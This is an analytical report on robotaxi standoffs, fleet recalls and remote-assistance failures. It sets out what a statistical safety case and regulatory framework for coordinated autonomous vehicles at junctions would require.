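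In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab blocking one another. Herger posted the video on 26 October in *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026) and called it the first three-way showdown on film. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese news report, the video shows the Waymo and the Zoox meeting head-on in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. The person filming said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried several times to reverse out of the way but could not. Neither account reports how long the standoff lasted or how it ended.

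The explanations come from commentators. Herger argues that companies trained their cars to deal with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. 凤凰网 attributes the standoff to the companies' separate algorithms, which it says cannot communicate or negotiate across brands. This explanation is plausible, but 凤凰网 cites no document from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla to support it.

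Autonomous cars from the same company can still get into a standoff. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* describes two that appeared to have touched and a third, coming the other way, that had stopped in front of them. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes an outside expert, Banafa, who believes that each car acts independently to stay safe and that too much caution can lead to indecision. It also mentions that six Waymos blocked traffic heading for a motorway ramp in the city in April 2024.

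Waymo's cars do have a link to the company. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator about flooded roads, Waymo said that it used information about the software on each vehicle to identify those affected, and that all of them had received an interim remedy. This shows that the company can identify and update its cars, but not that two of them can coordinate which goes first. The San Francisco incident suggests that any information they share did not resolve this in time.

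A narrow street also poses a different problem from the junctions in most research, because the whole stretch between the parked cars is one conflict zone. Once two cars have entered it from opposite ends, no passing order can clear it. One of them has to reverse, and any car behind it has to reverse first. Planners that only move cars forward along fixed paths cannot resolve this, so they would have to hold one car back before it entered.

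Even a clear rule about who goes first may not help if a car makes an ordinary driving error. In early November, two Waymos boxed in a Cybercab in Austin. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that the Cybercab's passenger said online that one Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and stopped in front of the Cybercab while the second came up behind. If that account is right, the wrong turn caused the problem, not a failed negotiation.

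Alvarez also cites Waymo's own figures, which show 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. Crash rates leave out cars that block a street without hitting anything, so these figures measure safety but not liveness.

### Waiting for a person

The dead-end standoff in San Francisco ended only after a Waymo employee arrived, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*. Motor1 reported in May 2026 that a driver stuck behind two stationary Waymos at a traffic light sat through ten green phases and then called the emergency services.

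Remote help works well when cars need it one at a time, but less well when many need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests had created a backlog.

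To see how quickly such a backlog can grow, suppose ten remote staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If a power failure produces 40 requests a minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes for an answer. In normal traffic, the same staff might answer almost at once, so a test with a few cars would not reveal the problem.

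After a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo on its way to collect a passenger blocked an ambulance, Waymo and emergency officials confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that the car obstructed the road for more than a minute and that a police officer got in and told the remote operator the car had to move. The ambulance took another route, and the Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the encounter did not significantly hinder the emergency response.

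Body-camera video released in June shows that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a block of flats in Dallas (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). The Austin Chronicle reported a fire official's account of a Waymo that entered a fire scene in Austin in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. The official said this compromised firefighters' safety.

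### One weakness in thousands of cars

The same newspaper quoted an Austin police lieutenant, William White, who had noticed that self-driving cars obeyed traffic signals more than they obeyed officers directing traffic by hand. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, partly because the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said it had filed the recall voluntarily to improve how its cars handle junctions with manual traffic control.

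An officer directing traffic can change who may enter the conflict zone while everything else in the scene stays the same. A coordination policy that takes its priorities from traffic lights, or from an agreement between cars, needs a way to let the officer's signals override those priorities. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes further complications, such as when a car loses sight of the officer or when someone without authority waves it through a red light.

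The recall covered every car because the weakness was in software they shared. Suppose a car misreads an officer in one of every 100 encounters. If errors were independent, three cars in a row would all make the mistake one time in a million. But if the error depends on something in the scene, such as poor light or an unusual gesture, cars with the same software will tend to make it together, and in the extreme case all three will fail one time in 100. Many learned policies in research have the same vulnerability because they use one network for every car.

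Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, although the first correction may not be enough. Waymo's second recall that month concerned closed motorway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the filing, which lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. California barred the company's cars from its motorways at around that time, and on 18 November Waymo suspended motorway driving across the country.

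## What a safety case for learned coordination would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. New United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles rely more on a manufacturer's safety case, safety management and monitoring of cars in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The rules require a driving system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

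That standard describes one driver, but two cars can each drive carefully and still collide because each has been told to go first. A safety case for coordination therefore also needs claims about the cars as a group.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Cars coordinate only in a defined operating area | Limits on place, speed and weather, and tests at those limits | A car that coordinates outside the area |
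| The hazard list is complete enough | Systematic analysis, records of near misses | A near miss that fits no hazard on the list |
| Two conflicting cars never have permission to enter at the same time | Proof of the message rules, simulation | One case of double permission |
| Cars remain safe when coordination fails | Tests with deliberate faults, braking trials | A car that cannot stop before the conflict zone |
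| Monitoring catches new problems early | Logs, with limits set in advance | A crash with causes that the logs could not have revealed |

### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose cars A and B approach a junction on crossing roads, and a roadside computer has told A to go first. A pedestrian steps out and A slows down, so the computer reverses the order and sends both cars a new message, but only B receives it. The pedestrian steps back, A speeds up again, and both cars head for the conflict zone with permission to enter.

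The operating area sets the numbers used in the rest of the argument. If it covers speeds up to 15 m/s, and the brakes and reaction delay are the same as in the earlier stopping-distance example, Car A needs up to about 23 m to stop on a dry road and 33 m on a wet one.

The hazard list should include an estimate of how often the message fails to arrive. If the radio loses 10 percent of messages at random and the computer sends each order five times, all five copies fail in one case out of 100,000. But radio links often fail in bursts. If a passing lorry blocks the signal for a second in one case out of 1,000, it can block all five copies. A safety case that assumed independent losses would then understate the failure rate by a factor of 100.

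Better message rules can remove most of this danger. The computer tells A to yield, waits for A's reply, and only then gives B permission. If the message to A is lost, A keeps its permission and B waits. If A's reply is lost, both cars wait until the computer tries again. No exchange over an unreliable link can guarantee that both cars end up with the same plan, but this rule doesn't need that guarantee, because a lost message delays the cars without giving both permission.

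The computer must also not change the order once A is too close to stop. If exchanging messages can take half a second, A travels another 7.5 m in that time, so the computer can reverse the order only while A is at least about 31 m from the zone on a dry road, or 40 m on a wet one. A model checker, a program that tries every sequence of events in a simplified model, can verify these rules. Engineers would then need to test the real software by dropping, delaying, repeating and reordering messages.

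A fallback has to cover failures of the rules themselves, such as a programming error that gives B permission too early. Car A's sensors can trigger a safety filter if they detect B in time. If a building hides B until A is 15 m from the zone, A can stop before the zone only from speeds up to about 11.7 m/s on a dry road or 9.8 m/s on a wet one. The operating area must therefore have a lower speed limit at that junction, or the safety case cannot count the sensors as a fallback there.

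Suppose coordination fails dangerously in one crossing out of 100,000, and the fallback fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, there will be one collision in 100 million crossings. But if half of the coordination failures come from an error in A's estimate of its own position, and the same error makes its safety filter fail, the collision rate is at least one in 200,000 crossings.

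After release, the cars and the computer should log every reversal, every lost message and every case of double permission. A single case of double permission is reason enough to switch coordination off, even if the cars missed each other by a wide margin.

Near misses can also give a warning before crashes occur. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper from October 2026 that tested two warning measures on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as riskier about 88 percent of the time, and time to collision about 83 percent. Neither measure would reveal that A and B have conflicting orders while they are still far apart, so coordinated cars also need a measure of such conflicts.

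### What simulation counts can prove

A test without collisions still leaves room for a collision rate above zero. If each of $n$ independent episodes has a probability $p$ of a collision, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

CoopDistill had no collisions in 480 intersection episodes. If those episodes were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its collision rate would be about 0.6 percent, or one collision in 160 episodes.

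However, Fang and colleagues used one set of 120 layouts at three penetration rates and another 120 layouts at the fourth. A layout that causes no trouble at one rate is less likely to cause trouble at another, so the repeats add less evidence than new layouts would. Counting each layout once gives 240 cases and a bound of about 1.2 percent. At the roundabout, they used the same layouts at all four rates, so there are 120 cases and the bound is about 2.5 percent.

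The comparison with MAPPO, which had collisions in four of the same 480 episodes, is also inconclusive. Only those four episodes had different collision outcomes. If the two methods were equally safe, each of the four would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all four would favour the same method is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=0.125$$

Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, which would take at least six such episodes. The evidence against MADQN is stronger, with a p-value of 0.004, because it had nine collisions across the three road layouts and CoopDistill had none. The repeated layouts weaken this result too.

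A safety case also needs a target collision rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the UN approach does not rely on explicit performance metrics, so a company would have to choose the rate and defend it. To show a rate below one collision per million crossings, it would need about three million crossings without a collision, or 4.7 million with one.

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cross 100 junctions a day would make three million crossings in 30 days. But if only one crossing in 100 involves a conflict with another CAV, the fleet would need about eight years to collect three million crossings that test coordination. A software update during that time could make the earlier evidence less relevant. A target of one collision per million crossings is also not especially strict, since it would allow this fleet about 37 collisions a year if it applied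 to every crossing.

### From hard scenes to road risk

The collision rate in hard simulated scenes cannot be converted directly into a risk on real roads, because road risk also depends on how common each scene is:

$$P(\text{collision})=\sum_x p(x)\,c(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often scene $x$ occurs on the road and $c(x)$ is the chance of a collision in it. The CoopDistill intersection tests use deliberately difficult scenes, so their collision rate could be higher than the rate in ordinary traffic. It could also be lower, because the tests leave out lost messages, pedestrians and cyclists.

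Importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events, makes dangerous scenes more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. If the simulation generates scene $x$ with probability $q(x)$, the estimate from $M$ runs is

$$\hat P=\frac1M\sum_{s=1}^{M}\frac{p(x_s)}{q(x_s)}\,C_s$$

where $C_s$ is 1 if run $s$ ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a reversal message goes missing in one real crossing out of 10,000. Engineers simulate 10,000 crossings and drop the message in half of them, so each collision in that half gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 crossings in that half end in a collision, the estimated risk from this hazard is one collision per million crossings. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million crossings to produce 50 such collisions.

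The method helps only with the hazard the engineers chose. If the other 5,000 runs have no collisions, the upper bound on all other risks is still about 0.06 percent, 600 times the risk they estimated for that hazard.

When engineers don't know which scenes are dangerous, they can use splitting. They simulate 1,000 crossings and save the state of the simulation whenever two cars come within a set threshold, such as 2 seconds of each other. They start 1,000 new runs from those saved states with different random disturbances, save the states where the gap falls to 1 second, and so on. If one run in ten reaches each new threshold and the sixth threshold is a collision, about 6,000 runs give an estimated collision rate of one in a million crossings.

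Neither method can correct a simulator that models brakes or human drivers inaccurately. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers' test environments, including virtual tools, will have to meet strict credibility criteria. Engineers could check the simulator's results for the missing message by repeating the same tests with real cars on a track and comparing where the cars stop.

### Hazards that come from the group

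Some hazards exist only because several vehicles depend on one another. Central and decentralised designs handle them differently.

| Hazard | Central controller | Decentralised policy |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw in every copy | Wrong orders can reach every car, but a separate onboard filter can block them | Both cars in a conflict can make the same error |
| Several versions or makers | Each version must work with the controller | Each version must work with all the others |
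| Lost messages | A car without permission can wait | A car must rely on its own sensors |
| False messages | One forged order can affect the whole junction, but roadside cameras can check positions | Each car in range must detect the false message itself |
| Pedestrians and cyclists without radios | Roadside sensors may detect hidden people, but one person can disrupt the whole plan | Each car can react immediately, but only to people it detects |
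| Failure of the central unit | Every car loses its orders at once | No effect, unless the policy needs a central broadcast |

Shared flaws matter because one car often corrects another's mistake. Suppose a car wrongly enters in one conflict out of 1,000, and the other car fails to brake for it one time in 1,000. If these errors were independent, they would coincide in one conflict out of a million. But if 5 percent of wrong entries come from a flaw that also stops the other car from braking, the rate rises to about one in 20,000. Using a different program for the safety filter reduces this risk if that program doesn't rely on the same faulty map or sensor data.

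Mixed software makes testing much harder for decentralised designs. If five makers each have two versions on the road, those ten versions can meet in 55 different pairs and 715 different groups of four, counting combinations that repeat a version. With a central controller, engineers can start by testing each version against the controller, although they still need to test cars with different brakes and response times together.

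A learned policy may misread cars it did not train with, a difficulty that hand-written protocols avoid. A policy that trained only with copies of itself may treat early braking as a sign that the other car will yield, but another maker's car might brake early because it is about to turn. Learned messages are even less portable. For example, the four numbers in the MAPS broadcast would be useless to a car that had not trained with the Master network.

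False messages can do more harm than lost ones. In the reversal example, an attacker could forge A's reply, and the computer would then give B permission while A still had permission too. A digital signature prevents this unless the attacker has stolen A's key. An attacker could also achieve the same effect by resending an old, genuine reply, so every order needs a unique number that the reply must include.

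A signature identifies a message's sender but doesn't prove the message is true. In the claim scheme of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues, a waiting car has priority over a moving one, so anyone with a valid key could hold up traffic by posing as a car waiting at the edge of the junction. To limit the harm, a car should enter only when it has permission and its own sensors show that the zone is clear. A false message could then delay the car, but it could cause a crash only if the sensors also failed.

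Both designs may fail to leave the road space that pedestrians and cyclists need. A person walking at 1.5 m/s takes almost 5 seconds to cross a 7 m road. A central plan that sends a car through every 1.5 seconds leaves no gap long enough, so the controller has to reserve one. Decentralised cars may each stop for the person, but a car that stops at the exit can still block the conflict zone for everyone else.

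If the central unit fails, cars that can no longer stop should complete their crossing, and the rest should stop and follow ordinary priority rules. If permissions expire after a short time, cars can do this without another message. A unit that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. At a junction with 20,000 crossings a day, about 7,300 crossings a year would depend on the fallback, so the safety case needs separate evidence that the fallback is safe.

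### What the standards cover and who answers for a joint decision

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), known as J3216, is the closest thing to a common vocabulary. It is an information report, so it sets no requirements, and it is not tied to any particular communications protocol. The 2020 edition lists four kinds of cooperation: sharing status (such as position reports by radio), sharing intentions, seeking agreement, and prescribing actions (as when a central controller commands each car's speed).

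UL 4600, a voluntary standard whose third edition was published in 2023, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address but sets no pass/fail criteria for its driving. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate, such as a learned policy misjudging gaps in low sunlight. A broken radio falls mainly under ISO 26262.

The UN rules come in two parallel versions. One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, passed on 24 June 2026 with the votes of the EU and eleven countries, including China, Japan and the United States (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). It does not bind manufacturers directly. Each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

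UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of motor vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) and is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Delegates also voted for it in June, but it is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026), so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) already sets separate EU rules for approving driving systems in fully automated vehicles.

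The UN text is weak on commands from outside the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal that counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft and found a definition only for remote termination. A British paper from October 2026 distinguishes remote assistance, which gives the car information while it drives itself, from remote driving, in which a remote user drives the car. A roadside computer that commands accelerations does not fit neatly into either category. The UN working group has listed both connectivity and remote assistance for its next phase, with proposals due by January 2029.

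The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that work on one began in March 2026. Companies must already report certain crashes, and NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary evaluation programme, as Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) notes. A House bill would require manufacturers of automated trucks to produce a safety case, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, but the proposed topics do not include coordination between vehicles.

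| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Who answers for a joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3216 | Revised April 2025, definitions only | One subject vehicle and those that cooperate with it | Nobody, because it sets no duties |
| UL 4600 | Third edition 2023, voluntary | An autonomous product | The product's maker, for its own product |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022, voluntary | Functions of a road vehicle | The developer, for its own function |
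| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | A type of vehicle | The manufacturer, for its own vehicle |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established, awaiting national adoption | A vehicle with a driving system | Depends on national law |
| US federal rules | Performance standard in preparation | A vehicle and its equipment | The manufacturer, for its own vehicle |

None of these clearly assigns responsibility for a decision that several vehicles make together. In another October paper, the British approval authority lists unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties of a simpler case, approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. A roadside computer would make responsibility even harder to assign, because it belongs to no vehicle. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls on regulators to keep responsibility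 and liability clear.

One solution is to divide the safety case. The junction's operator would guarantee that two conflicting cars never have permission at the same time, and each manufacturer would guarantee that its cars stop before the zone unless they have permission. After a crash, investigators could tell from the logs which guarantee had failed. Decentralised cars have no operator, so their manufacturers would need a shared protocol and an organisation responsible for it. Otherwise, two manufacturers could each show that their car followed its policy correctly, and nobody would be responsible for the policies being incompatible.

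### A staged release

US exemptions for unconventional vehicles provide a model for gradual release. NHTSA now sets operating terms that can allow a small, limited service at first and widen as the system develops. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that the robotaxi company Zoox received an exemption in July 2026 to operate 2,500 vehicles for two years under enhanced oversight.

A plan for coordinated cars could follow the same pattern. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and a regulator might reasonably choose others.

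| Stage | Condition for moving on | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with lost, late and forged messages | 3,000 lost reversals without double permission or a collision | One case of either |
| Test track with real cars, on wet and dry roads | 300 lost reversals in which every car without permission stops before the zone | One car that fails to stop |
| Public roads, where cars calculate an order but follow normal priority rules | An upper bound on lost reversals below 1 in 10,000 crossings | A loss rate above 1 in 1,000 in any week |
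| One junction with safety drivers, one software version and speeds up to 9 m/s | 30,000 conflicts between CAVs without a collision or an intervention to prevent one | One collision, one double permission, or more than one deadlock per 1,000 conflicts |
| More junctions without safety drivers, adding one version or maker at a time | 3 million conflicts between CAVs without a collision | One collision or double permission |

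The early stages put an upper bound on the risk from a lost reversal message. With no failures in 3,000 simulated cases, the chance of a collision after a lost reversal is below 0.1 percent. If reversals are lost in fewer than one in 10,000 crossings, this hazard causes less than one collision per 10 million crossings. The bounds on collision chance and message loss each hold with 95 percent confidence, so the combined bound holds with at least 90 percent confidence if the simulator is accurate. The track tests check the simulator's accuracy, but 300 successful stops alone show only that the chance of a collision after a lost reversal is below about 1 percent.

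For a decentralised policy that does not use permissions, the equivalent of double permission is two cars planning to occupy the zone at the same time when at least one of them can no longer stop. Counting these cases requires the cars to log their plans.

The plan also has to specify in advance how testing may resume after a collision. A policy with a true rate of one collision per million conflicts has a 5 percent chance of completing three million without one. If the company could restart the count after every collision without changing the policy, and ignore the earlier results, the policy would eventually pass, after about 20 attempts on average.

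A strict rule can also reject a good policy. A policy ten times safer than the target still has a 26 percent chance of at least one collision in three million conflicts. The regulator could let the company continue to 4.7 million conflicts after a single collision, but this would raise the probability of passing a policy at the limit from 5 to almost 8 percent. Keeping it at 5 percent would require longer counts from the start. If the company changes the policy after a collision, it should repeat the earlier stages, start a new count for the new version and keep the old results on record.
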